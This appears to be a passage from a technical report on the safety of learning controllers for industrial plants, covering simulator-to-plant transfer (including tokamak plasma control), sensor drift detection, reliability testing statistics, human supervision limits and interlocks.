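### Water plants, sea gates and a factory's heating

Several recent projects have used learning controllers on physical systems, but most of them did their exploring elsewhere.

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a three-day trial on a real heating network in a research factory. The network has two generators that produce both heat and electricity, a boiler and heat storage. The controller learned in a simulator, as Yokogawa's did for the Fadhili gas plant, so it did not explore on the real network. Its designers also limited it to three choices for each piece of equipment and made it run a generator for at least three hours before stopping it.

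The controller ran stably but performed worse than the existing rules, although it had been well ahead in simulation. Energy cost 8.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.3 under the rules, and the measured shortfall from the target supply temperature was 3.5°C, compared with 1.1°C. A backup returned control to the rules if the temperature in the middle of a storage tank went outside a wide range (45 to 85°C during production), so a controller could easily miss the 70°C supply target by a few degrees without triggering it. The trial was short and the two controllers started from different conditions, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, avoiding live exploration clearly hurts performance when the simulator doesn't match the plant. Lademann and colleagues consider live learning feasible on this network, but say it would need safe exploration and methods that learn from less data.

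The consequences of a bad trial can rule out live exploration altogether. *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (2026) describes a controller for 14 gates between the sea and a fjord on Denmark's west coast. The researchers judged that learning on the real gates was not feasible, because each mistake would affect the surroundings. They built a digital twin, a simulator that estimates water levels in the sea and the fjord, and the controller keeps learning in it during operation. They call this online learning, although the controller makes its trials in the digital twin and not on the real gates.

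The closest recent case to learning on a live plant comes from water treatment. The Logic's *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world* describes software from the Canadian company RL Core, which uses sensor data to keep adjusting the dose of cleaning chemicals and how often a plant washes its filters. ABmunis' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* reports possible gains from a pilot in a small Alberta town, including 13% less chemical use and 15% less water wasted in cleaning the filters. ABmunis doesn't give a baseline, the length of the pilot or the number of violations, so these figures are weak evidence of whether the learning was safe.

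RL Core's safeguards resemble those at the chiller plant. According to Amii's *How do we ensure AI makes safe choices?* (2025), the company works with operators beforehand to set hard limits on quantities such as chemical concentrations and pump speeds. The software learns within those limits, and operators can always take over. Revan MacQueen, an engineer at the company, says plants will still need operators because so many things can happen that the program can't handle by itself. In 2026 the company launched a product that, according to WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, keeps adapting to changing conditions. RL Core could provide good evidence by publishing how often its controllers broke a limit while learning.

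### Choosing how a controller should learn

Even if every action is within its limits, someone still has to set the controller's learning rate. The controller overreacts to each new sample if the rate is too high and barely improves if it is too low. Engineers often find a good rate by trying several, which on a live plant means running some controllers that learn badly.

Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, tried to avoid tuning on the running plant at a filtration pilot in Drayton Valley. They had more than two years of records from 480 sensor channels but no simulator, so they built a stand-in from the records. It finds past moments similar to the present one and replays what happened next. Because it uses only recorded changes, it doesn't generate readings that the plant has never produced. They then tested different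 learning rates on the stand-in and compared the results with a replay of later data from the real plant.

The stand-in generated realistic sequences of membrane pressure for 30,000 steps, though other sensors were harder to simulate. It generally ranked the learning rates correctly. Two neural-network models tended to break down after about 50 to 100 steps and ranked the learning rates poorly. As a precaution, Coblin and colleagues built five versions of the stand-in, each missing a different part of the records, and judged each learning rate by its worst ranking among the five.

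The learning program predicted sensor readings but didn't control the plant. That makes the result less relevant to exploration, because records of normal operation can't show what an untried action would do. If nobody has halved the chemical dose on a day with muddy water, the closest match in the records will have a different dose or cleaner water. The method could keep some bad learning programs off a plant, but it can't identify which new actions are safe.

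### A trial with a mock limit

Engineers could test whether live exploration is safe by giving the controller a stricter limit than the plant needs. For example, if a building's water must stay below 7.0°C, the controller would have to keep it below 6.0°C. Crossing the stricter limit would do no harm, so the engineers could count every crossing and measure its size. The real limit and the interlocks would stay in place.

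Each week, the plant would switch at random between the old rules, a learning controller that never explores, and one that explores in 5% of its actions. The two learning controllers would keep separate data. Comparing them would show how much energy exploration saves, which the earlier tests could not show. If the difference is negligible after a year, there is no reason to accept the risk of exploring.

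The engineers would also check whether the controller's margins are wide enough. With $\alpha$ at 2 and normally distributed errors, a reading should exceed its prediction plus margin about 2.3% of the time. If this happens 10% of the time, the true errors are about 1.6 times as large as the networks' disagreement suggests, and $\alpha$ should be at least 3. The check should use only actions that the controller chose, because a search through 100,000 candidates tends to find those whose risks the networks underestimate.

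The same plant could test a barrier filter, a learned safety layer and SafeOpt, with SafeOpt limited to one or two settings. Each would first run under ordinary conditions. The engineers would then violate its assumptions, for example by partly closing a valve or shifting a sensor's reading by half a degree, and see how far the water temperature went past the mock limit before anyone noticed. If the crossings stayed rare and small, the engineers could move the mock limit closer to the real one, a tenth of a degree at a time.

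## Distributional shift when the plant changes

A controller can explore a plant safely and learn it well, but what it learned can be wrong a year later because the plant has changed. The controller can most easily detect changes that produce readings it has never received, but many changes produce no such readings.

### How plants change

Luo and colleagues describe how a chiller loses capacity and efficiency over months or years through fouling, the buildup of mineral scale, biofilm, dirt and corrosion on its heat exchangers. When someone cleans a heat exchanger, efficiency jumps back up. A controller that learned from the dirty chiller then has the wrong model of the clean one, so even good maintenance causes distributional shift. Wear gradually changes pumps and valves in a similar way.

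Replacing equipment changes the plant abruptly. A new pump may move more water at the same setting, so the same action has a different effect. Software changes can also alter what an action does. During the chiller trials, engineers several times changed the program that turned the controller's actions into equipment commands.

Refineries and chemical works also face changes in feedstock. Heavier crude oil boils at higher temperatures, so a furnace setting that suited last month's crude may be wrong for this month's, and the controller may have no sensor that measures composition. *HOFLON* (2025), a paper on controlling start-ups and switches between product grades, describes the underlying problem. A controller trained on past records can't accurately estimate the value of combinations of conditions and actions that the records don't contain. Common remedies keep the controller's actions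 close to those the plant took before, but those actions may be unsafe with the new crude.

Unusual weather can create conditions that a plant's records don't cover, or change which actions are available. In cold weather, some chiller plants can switch to free cooling, which cools the water without running the compressors. Free cooling has its own settings and limits, so a controller trained in summer will have learned little about it.

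Finally, sensors go wrong. Luo and colleagues found sensors that were stuck on one value, jumped suddenly or gave physically impossible readings. Automatic checks caught many of these faults during operation. The team found others only by watching the controller closely, or after the safeguards had taken control away from it.

### A drifting sensor behind a normal reading

Slow drift is harder to catch than a jump. If $x$ is the true water temperature and $b$ is the sensor's error, the sensor reads $y=x+b$. The control loop holds the reading at the setpoint $r$, so the true temperature is

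$$x=r-b.$$

Suppose the setpoint is 7.0°C and the sensor drifts over ten months until it reads 1 K too high. The display shows 7.0°C throughout, but the water ends up at 6.0°C. If the sensor drifts as far the other way, the water ends up at 8.0°C and the display still shows 7.0°C.

Uncertainty estimates can miss this because they mostly respond to unfamiliar inputs. The chiller controller's ten networks would keep receiving a supply temperature of 7.0°C, as in training, so their disagreement should stay small. A few other readings would change, such as the chiller's power use, which would rise by about 3% to make the colder water, but ordinary changes in weather and load can easily hide that. Daily retraining could make the drift harder to notice, because the networks would learn the higher power as normal. This argument is based on how the loop works, not on measurements, and a sudden or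 large error might well make the networks disagree.

Simulations in *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) suggest the same for predictive control. The researchers gradually distorted the controller's measurements without changing the physical system. A standard predictive controller relied on the distorted measurements and never eliminated its tracking error. A robust version, which leaves extra room for errors, kept a feasible plan but could not correct the measurements either, because allowing for the size of an error doesn't reveal its direction.

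### An energy-balance check

Physics gives a way to find the drifting sensor. Water flowing at $\dot m$ kilograms per second and warming by $\Delta T$ carries heat at a rate of

$$Q=\dot m\,c\,\Delta T,$$

where $c$ is about 4.19 kJ per kilogram per kelvin. Suppose 100 kg/s of chilled water leaves the plant at 6°C and returns from the building at 12°C. It has warmed by 6 K and carries about 2,510 kW. If the supply sensor reads 7°C, the rise appears to be 5 K and the same sum gives about 2,095 kW.

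The cross-check against the condenser-water loop, which can expose a manipulated sensor, also works here. If that loop's instruments show 2,960 kW and the compressor's meter shows 450 kW, the heat from the building must be 2,510 kW. The chilled-water sensors show 17% less than that, so the readings can't all be correct, even though each looks normal by itself.

The check has limited precision. If the flow meters have a typical error of 2% and the thermometers 0.1 K, and the condenser water also warms by 6 K, the two estimates of the building's heat will typically differ by just under 5%. An engineer who sets the threshold at three times that to avoid false alarms will act only on differences above about 14%, which corresponds to a sensor error of nearly 0.9 K.

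Some faults don't disturb the energy balance. If both chilled-water sensors read 1 K too high, the measured temperature rise is still correct, so the balance holds even though the building gets water at the wrong temperature. Fouling doesn't disturb it either, because a dirty chiller still conserves energy.

### From a simulator to a fusion machine

The gap between a simulator and a real machine is a kind of distributional shift that is present from the start of operation. The best-documented tests come from nuclear fusion. A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that it conducts electricity, away from the walls. The plasma can become unstable within milliseconds, so its controller must work without human help.

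*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's work on TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. A learned controller was trained entirely in a simulator and then ran on the machine with no further training. A conventional controller first formed the plasma, then the learned controller took over, reading magnetic sensors and coil currents and setting the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

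In the basic test, the controller had to change the plasma's current, stretch the plasma, move it by 10 cm and bring it back. The researchers aimed to stay within 5 kiloamperes (kA) of the target current and 2 cm of the target shape, and the typical errors were 0.62 kA and 0.75 cm. The software that reconstructs the plasma's boundary after an experiment is accurate only to about 1 cm, so the shape error was about as small as anyone could measure. In another experiment, with a different target and extra heating that notably changed the plasma, the shape error was 1.4 cm.

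Some quantities stayed slightly off target for as long as the controller ran. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, treated this persistent error as one of the method's main drawbacks compared with traditional feedback. They gave the controller the error and its accumulated total, which works much like the integral term in a PID loop. Together with other changes, this improved shape accuracy by up to 65% in simulation, and new experiments on TCV supported these results.

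The Luxembourg company Next Step Fusion then tried a similar approach on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego nearly twice the size of TCV. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes controllers that read raw magnetic sensors and commanded 18 coils 4,000 times a second.

Their first controllers became less accurate when the real plasma differed from the training conditions. One held the plasma's centre in place under stronger heating than in its reference case, but the outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall. Another had trained on a reference plasma heated only in short bursts of 2 megawatts. It missed its targets by more during continuous heating at 7.5 megawatts, then recovered when the heating stopped.

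The first controllers had been trained on simulated runs in which the plasma cooled. The team then trained new ones with temperature and density profiles that stayed constant during each run. These profiles were measured in real experiments and multiplied by a different factor for each run. The new controllers kept the shape within about 1.5 cm of its target and the centre within 1 cm, and changes in heating had no visible effect on the centre. However, the height of the X-point, a crossing in the magnetic field that helps direct the plasma's exhaust, was typically 4 cm off. The errors were similar across 11 experiments, which Subbotin and colleagues took as a sign that the difference between simulator and machine was the main limit on precision.

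A third set of experiments used moving targets. Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, ran one controller in the simulator it was trained in, in a second simulator and on DIII-D. The controller had to hold the plasma's centre at one of two positions, 2.5 cm apart, and move the X-point sideways by 5 cm. The table gives its average errors in centimetres.

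| Task | Shape: training simulator | Shape: second simulator | Shape: DIII-D | X-point: training simulator | X-point: second simulator | X-point: DIII-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the centre at 1.685 m | 4.02 | 4.50 | 3.41 | 1.03 | 2.76 | 6.91 |
| Centre at 1.660 m, X-point at 1.36 m | 4.19 | 3.42 | 2.58 | 1.47 | 2.50 | 2.80 |
| Same centre, X-point moved to 1.31 m | 5.59 | 3.73 | 3.16 | 2.08 | 2.63 | 4.15 |

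The real plasma matched its target shape better than either simulated plasma, but its X-point error was larger in every case, reaching 6.91 cm compared with at most 2.76 cm in the simulators. The X-point's horizontal position followed its command closely, so most of the error was probably vertical, as in the earlier experiments.

Sorokin and colleagues suggest that DIII-D's raw magnetic readings may contain a constant offset. Engineers have calibrated the machine's usual reconstruction software to absorb that offset, so it doesn't affect the conventional controller, which relies on this software. The learned controller bypassed the software and may therefore have lacked the correction. If so, a sensor error caused the controller to err without making the plasma unstable, much like the drifting thermometer in the chiller plant.

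These experiments are good evidence that a controller can transfer from a simulator to a difficult machine, but not that it will outperform the controller already there. In the second simulator, the conventional controller, which had been tuned for that operating point, had a smaller shape error on all three tasks (1.9 to 2.7 cm against 3.4 to 4.5 cm). After nine successful runs on DIII-D, Next Step Fusion's chief executive told NS Energy that he wouldn't claim an improvement before peer review, and the later comparison supports his caution. Transfer is also easier here because researchers have good equations for a plasma in a magnetic field. The factory heating network that Lademann and colleagues studied was harder to simulate well, and their controller lost its advantage on the real equipment.

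### Training on many versions of the plant

Both fusion teams relied on domain randomisation, which means training a controller on many versions of the simulator instead of one. If $\theta$ stands for properties that the designers are unsure of, such as the plasma's resistance, the controller maximises its average performance over a range of values:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta)}\bigl[J(\pi,\theta)\bigr].$$

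At the start of each simulated run on TCV, the program drew new parameter values from ranges taken from real experiments. The controller never received these values, so it had to learn actions that worked for all of them. A chiller team could vary fouling, pump wear and sensor offsets in the same way.

This works only for differences that somebody thought to include. TCV's power supplies, for example, could get stuck at zero when a coil's current changed direction. Degrave and colleagues knew about this, so they penalised currents near zero, and the controller learned to use higher voltages when reversing a coil. They also ended simulated runs that reached conditions where they knew the simulator was poor.

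Too much variation in training can also make a controller worse. Sorokin and colleagues switched off a random 30% of 114 magnetic sensors in each training run, because 33 of the real ones were out of use. In simulation with those 33 disabled, the shape error was 4.1 cm, compared with 3.4 cm for a controller trained with exactly those 33 switched off. Switching off only 10% in training gave an error of 5.4 cm. Switching off 50% gave a slightly better average of 3.9 cm, but the controller lost the intended plasma configuration for some target shapes. The method handles missing sensors, which engineers identify before each experiment, but not working sensors that give false readings.

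### Noticing that something has changed

Change detection means watching for evidence that the plant no longer behaves as it did. A standard method adds up small discrepancies so that a slow drift can't hide in daily noise. For the energy balance, let $e_t$ be the amount by which today's mismatch exceeds the usual one, in percent. The running total is

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+e_t-k),$$

and an alarm sounds when $S_t$ passes a threshold $h$. Suppose the mismatch normally varies by about 2% from day to day, $k$ is 1 and $h$ is 8. A supply sensor that drifts by 0.1 K a month adds about 1.7 percentage points of mismatch a month. The alarm should sound after about five weeks, when the sensor is wrong by only 0.12 K, whereas the single check needed nearly 0.9 K. With no drift at all, there would be a false alarm about once a year.

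Fouling needs a different comparison because it doesn't disturb the energy balance. Engineers could save a copy of the controller's energy model on the day the controller starts and never retrain that copy. If the plant gradually uses more energy than the copy predicts for the same weather, load and settings, something has deteriorated. Engineers can't tell from either alarm which component is at fault, and cleaning a heat exchanger may also set off either one.

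An ensemble might detect drift better if its members relied on different sensors. The chiller controller's ten networks shared the same inputs, so a false reading would distort all of their outputs at once. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) describes an ensemble in which each member has a 50% chance of receiving data from any given sensor, and which keeps adapting while it runs. When errors in two of its readings grew steadily, a simulated running robot got significantly further before collapsing with this adaptation than without it. It also partly recovered after losing a sensor completely. A plant would need a warning well before any such collapse.

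*Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (O'Neill, 2021) proposes a method for heating and cooling buildings that makes several estimates of a temperature and gives the learning controller the one that seems most accurate. The method significantly reduced temperature violations under a variety of sensor faults, but it works only if at least one of the estimates is still good.

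### Retraining and falling back

Engineers who know the plant has changed can retrain the controller. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes further training on data from the real process when the model used for earlier training doesn't match it. But retraining on readings from a faulty thermometer would adapt the controller further to the wrong temperatures, so engineers need to check the instruments first.

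*Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption* (2026) argues against waiting to retrain until a plant breaks a limit. The plants it covers separate gases by repeatedly raising and lowering the pressure in a bed of material. A gradual change may take many cycles to cause a violation, and the plant then keeps operating outside its limits while it settles and produces the new training data. The proposed method instead starts retraining when an indicator computed from the plant's readings reaches a chosen value. It makes small random changes around the current settings, waits for the plant to settle after each one, and adjusts the existing network gently.

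This is better than waiting for a violation, but it means experimenting on a plant just when the controller's model has become unreliable. The best conditions for collecting new data also depend on the type of disturbance, so somebody has to work out roughly what has gone wrong before retraining can fix it.

The alternative is to hand control to a simpler system. Subbotin and colleagues suggest that a future fusion power plant could define a narrow range of normal operation, treat anything outside it as a failure, and respond with machine protection. Designers can map such a range in advance. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) tested a controller for another tokamak, EAST, on 1,024 simulated targets. It reached the desired configuration and kept it to the end in 73 to 74% of cases for currents up to 300 kA, but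 in only 28% above that. They also found a simple rule that separated most successes from failures. At 350 kA, for instance, the rule requires a plasma radius of more than about 34 cm. Operators could reject targets that fail such a rule, although a rule derived from a simulator includes the simulator's errors.

A fallback controller protects against a bad network but not against a faulty instrument that both controllers use. In the chiller plant, the old rules would rely on the same drifting thermometer and hold the water at the same wrong temperature. On DIII-D, the conventional controller would probably have been a useful fallback, because its calibrated reconstruction uses the raw readings differently. The old rules may also be out of date if engineers wrote them for a pump that has since been replaced.

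### Whether the target gives a warning

Operators get early warning of changes that worsen a metered target, such as energy use. Fouling raises a chiller's energy use long before the chiller fails to cool the building, so an operator who corrects for weather and load can spot it in time.

Other changes make the target look better. When the supply thermometer reads too low, as in the hospital example, energy use falls and the first sign of trouble may be a damp operating theatre. Reduced flow through a chiller might also save pump energy until the water freezes and the tubes burst. In these cases the operator can detect the shift from the target only after the harm, if at all, and so depends on separate instruments and interlocks.

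The reward may not be available while the controller runs. Tracey and colleagues note that their program computes it only in training and not on the tokamak. The reward can include quantities that are known exactly only in simulation, so a team that wants to use it as an alarm has to estimate it on the real machine.

### A year of hidden faults

A plant team could measure all this by having one group deliberately introduce faults over a year, on dates that the operators and the controller's developers don't know. The group would add an error to the supply thermometer in software, growing by 0.1 K a week, partly close a valve to imitate wear, and clean a heat exchanger without updating the controller. It would test both the learning controller and the old rules on the same faults. To enforce the real temperature limit, it would use a separate thermometer that neither the controller nor the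 developers can read.

The group would run four alarms side by side, based on the networks' disagreement, the energy balance, the old copy of the energy model and the plain energy meter. For each fault it would record which alarm sounded first and how far the true temperature had moved by then, and it would count false alarms in the weeks without faults. If the networks' disagreement rises before the thermometer is wrong by half a kelvin, uncertainty estimates detect drift better than the argument above suggests. If the plain energy meter usually gives the first warning, the engineers are right to rely on a measurable target. If only the energy balance catches the drift in time, plants with learning controllers need more independent instruments, regardless of how much their networks disagree.

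The puzzle at DIII-D would take less work to resolve. Researchers could add the suspected offset to the magnetic readings in the second simulator and rerun the same controller. If the X-point error rises from 2.76 cm to nearly 7 cm, the offset is probably the cause. If it barely changes, something else about the real plasma is missing from both simulators.

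## Scalable oversight when dangerous failures are rare

Operators can use a chiller plant's energy meter to score its controller every five minutes, or about 105,000 times a year, but no meter shows the chance that the controller will burst a chiller's tubes. Real accidents are too rare to show within a year which alarms work. Testers can find out in that time by planting faults, because they decide how often the faults occur.

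Suppose one controller causes such an accident once in a million hours on average, and another causes one every 100,000 hours. The first has a 99% chance of getting through a year without an accident, and the second has a 92% chance. An operator who watched both for a year would probably notice no difference in safety. If an accident costs \$10 million, the second controller's extra risk costs \$90 an hour on average. But if it also saves \$20 an hour in energy, it will look like the better controller on the energy meter until an accident happens.

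Amodei and colleagues hoped that a system could learn from occasional checks of its true objective and frequent signals that are easier to obtain. They suggested experiments in which a program receives its reward in only 10% of episodes, and thought industrial control might be a natural area for later tests. This could work for problems that an inspection can reveal, such as a damp room or a worn bearing. It works much less well for rare accidents, because even a perfect yearly check will nearly always find that no accident has happened. Evidence about rare accidents has to come from very long tests, from people who can step in, or from safeguards that work when the controller is wrong.

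### How long a test has to last

Suppose that dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of running for $T$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$, a team needs a failure-free run so long that a controller with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of completing it:

$$e^{-\lambda T}\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad T\ge\frac{\ln 20}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

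For a failure rate of one per million hours, $T$ is about 3 million hours, which is 342 years for one plant or 125 days for 1,000 identical plants. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same 3 million hours, and 4.6 million for 99% confidence.

One failure during the test raises the testing needed for 95% confidence to 4.7 million hours, and two raise it to 6.3 million. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) used a more cautious method that allows for runs that are not independent, and also found that each extra failure means significantly more testing. Under that method, a record without failures can give less confidence than a record with a few. A plausible explanation is that a perfect record may only mean that the runs were so alike that thousands of them tested little more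 than one did.

The 1,000 plants have this problem too. A 125-day test that starts in May ends in early September, so none of the plants is tested in winter. If they are all in one region, they also have the same heatwaves.

Aviation needs much lower failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years on average to produce a single failure. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

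A chiller controller is easier to test than flight software because it is slow. At one decision every five minutes, it makes 36 million decisions in 3 million hours. If a computer could simulate and check each decision in a tenth of a second, the whole test would take 42 days, or ten hours on 100 computers. Butler and Finelli accept that this kind of accelerated test can work for slow systems, but they point out that someone also has to determine whether each answer was correct. The test also measures only the failure rate in the simulator. It could find a dangerous combination of a hot day and a failed pump, but it could not find a frozen chiller if the simulator leaves out freezing.

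### What the count assumes

According to Ladkin and Littlewood, many developers want to "put in the numbers" from their operating records and claim a level of reliability. They describe a client whose operating system has run for about 100 million hours without a failure of the relevant function. The number of hours is more than enough, but the calculation is valid only if future inputs have the same distribution as past ones, and Ladkin and Littlewood can't see how anyone could show this for an operating system.

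One of their examples shows why similar inputs are not enough. Some critical software has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. In this mode, the software routinely fails to do its critical job. Operating records usually omit this mode because nobody considers it part of normal use. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail there despite its perfect record. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS in any way. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

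The calculation also assumes that the chance of failure stays constant and that somebody detects every failure. A plant with a learning controller can violate all three assumptions, because fouling and new equipment change the inputs, retraining changes the chance of failure, and slow damage can go undetected for years.

### A controller that changes every day

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires any reliability claim to be based on testing of the same version of the software. BCOOLER, the chiller controller that Luo and colleagues tested, retrained its networks every day. Suppose that 1,000 plants shared such a controller and all switched to a new version every midnight. Each version would collect 24,000 hours of operation. With no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be one per 8,000 hours, or roughly one per plant per year. If every plant retrained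 on its own data, each version would collect only 24 hours, and the bound would be one failure every eight hours. The controllers might be far safer than that, but 24 hours of operation would be too little to demonstrate it.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the main international guidance on AI in functional safety (the engineering of systems that keep equipment in a safe state), raises the same objection. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*. The guidance warns that continuous improvement undermines verification because the system's behaviour gradually drifts from what engineers tested.

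Conventional software has a milder version of the problem, because each bug fix creates a new program. Butler and Finelli studied models that predict a program's reliability from its past improvement. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to be reliable enough for aircraft, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. A retrained network may not even improve steadily, because new data can make it worse.

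One way to reduce the problem is to retrain less often. But even if the 1,000 plants updated their shared controller only every four months, each version would complete the 3 million hours needed to show that it was safe at about the time it was replaced.

Another way is to reuse evidence from earlier versions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites methods that do this by assuming the new version is an improvement. For a controller that has just retrained on data from a drifting sensor, this assumption is the one most in doubt.

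Strong confidence from other sources also shortens the test. Suppose an assessor is already 90% sure that a controller will never fail dangerously, and thinks that otherwise it fails once in a million hours. By Bayes' theorem, about 750,000 failure-free hours, a quarter of the usual requirement, raise that confidence to 95%. However, the original 90% needs a justification, which is hard to find for a neural network that nobody can inspect line by line.

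Retesting every version in a simulator overnight seems the most practical option for a slow controller. It would catch a version that retraining made worse in ordinary conditions, but not one that became dangerous in a way the simulator can't represent.

### People as supervisors

If tests can't establish a low failure rate, a person could watch the controller and step in. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic argument against relying on this. Designers automate a plant because they consider operators unreliable, then leave operators the jobs that the designers couldn't automate, including taking over when something has gone badly wrong. But operators who rarely control the plant lose their skill and have only a vague idea of its present state, and they get even less practice as the automation becomes more reliable.

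Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer makes decisions because it can consider more factors more quickly than a person, a person can't check those decisions in real time. A chiller controller makes 288 decisions a day, each with up to 12 settings. An operator who spent two minutes on each decision would need 9.6 hours a day for a single plant.

People watching for rare events become less attentive within an hour. In experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial in even steps and pressed a key when it occasionally made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. Mackworth's pointer made 24 double steps an hour, while a good controller might do something dangerous once in several years. The Tempe operator, who watched television while her test car drove itself, had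 a job much closer to monitoring such a controller than to watching Mackworth's pointer.

Alarms are supposed to solve this by alerting the operator only when necessary. A common guideline in the process industries is that an operator can handle an average of about one alarm every ten minutes. In 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and an explosion followed several hours later. The UK's Health and Safety Executive found that the two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, one every 2.4 seconds. The alarms that could have helped them identify the problem were displayed among all the others.

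An optimising controller can add to this load by running close to limits, as in Sutton's refinery example. If a controller cut the margin on each of BCOOLER's 24 sensor limits from 3 standard deviations to 1.5, the average number of readings beyond their limits would rise from 0.03 to 1.6, so at least one alarm would usually be active.

The operator also needs enough time to respond. If a vessel's pressure is 5 bar below its danger point and rises by 0.5 bar a minute, there are ten minutes to notice the alarm, find the cause, act, and wait for the plant to respond. A controller that keeps the vessel 2 bar below the danger point leaves four minutes. People's response times vary widely. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. Some took about 2 seconds and others up to about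 26. Designers who plan for the average response time will therefore misjudge how long many operators need.

Intervening can itself cause an accident. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who takes over from an automated car because they don't know the road is icy and can't understand why the car is going so slowly. People are good at supervising problems that develop over hours and look wrong to someone who knows the plant, but poor at catching a rare, fast failure after months without incident.

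### Systems that only advise

A system that only advises gives the operator time to think. The trade magazine Chemical Processing describes one at Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals business with sites in Marl and Antwerp. Evonik's models combine machine learning with equations for the heat and chemical reactions in the process. They draw on more than a million simulations the company ran in advance, so they can recommend new settings within seconds when the feedstock changes. Operators review each recommendation before acting on it.

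In late 2024, Evonik introduced a dashboard based on these models for one process, the distillation of 1-butene. Daily steam use was 6% lower on average afterwards, and the product stayed within specifications. This is a before-and-after comparison, so changes in feedstock, production or weather could explain part of the difference. It is fairly good evidence that such advice can save energy, but not that the advice is safe, because the dashboard may have made dangerous recommendations that operators rejected.

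Evonik could find out by publishing how often its operators reject a recommendation and why. Each rejection is an expert check on the true objective, and Amodei and colleagues wanted learning systems to use such occasional checks. But an operator who has accepted hundreds of good recommendations may stop examining them, and rejections would then fall even if the advice had not improved. Evonik is also developing a way to transfer the results to its control systems automatically. Google automated this step after its operators found following the advice tedious.

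Companies are similarly cautious about industrial networks, the equipment that connects a plant's controllers. Timo Lindfors, head of the network business at the IT company Advania, told the Finnish outlet ETN that he knew of no industrial site in Finland where AI changes such a network without human approval. Customers want to know in advance what the AI proposes to do, why, and what the risks are. In many critical environments, a second expert has to check even changes made by people. Lindfors wants AI to present a plan for undoing each change before it makes the change.

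That requirement is sensible for a network, where an engineer can usually restore the old configuration. It is less useful for process settings, because restoring the old flow doesn't repair a burst tube. Lindfors also expects companies to start with tasks whose effects they can contain and to loosen the limits as those tasks go well. Loosening them seems to call for caution, because after 100 changes without a serious fault, the rate of serious faults could still be as high as 3%.

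### Interlocks with a reliability that engineers can measure

An interlock can make rare accidents much easier to assess. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level limits how often a safety function may fail when needed or, for a continuous function, how many dangerous failures it may have per hour. The table shows these limits with the failure-free experience that Ladkin and Littlewood calculate is needed for 95% confidence.

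| Level | Failures per demand, below | Demands needed | Failures per hour, below | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

If the controller drives the plant to a dangerous state $D$ times per hour and the interlock fails with probability $p$ each time, the accident rate is

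$$\text{accident rate}=D\times p,$$

provided that the interlock's failures are independent of the controller's. An accident rate of one per million hours is then possible if the controller needs the interlock less than once in 10,000 hours and the interlock fails less than once in 100 demands. Showing the first takes 30,000 hours without a demand, which ten identical plants can collect in 125 days. Showing the second takes 300 successful tests. If each claim has 95% confidence, both together have at least 90%. This is a much smaller task than running 1,000 plants for 125 days.

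Retraining the controller also invalidates less of the evidence for this argument. The interlock doesn't learn, so its 300 tests stay valid when the controller changes. Only the 30,000 hours need collecting again, and 100 plants can do that in less than two weeks.

Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions are also easier to meet for an interlock than for a controller that retains memory and learns. Unlike such a controller, many protection systems return to the same initial state after each use, so the outcome of one demand doesn't affect the next.

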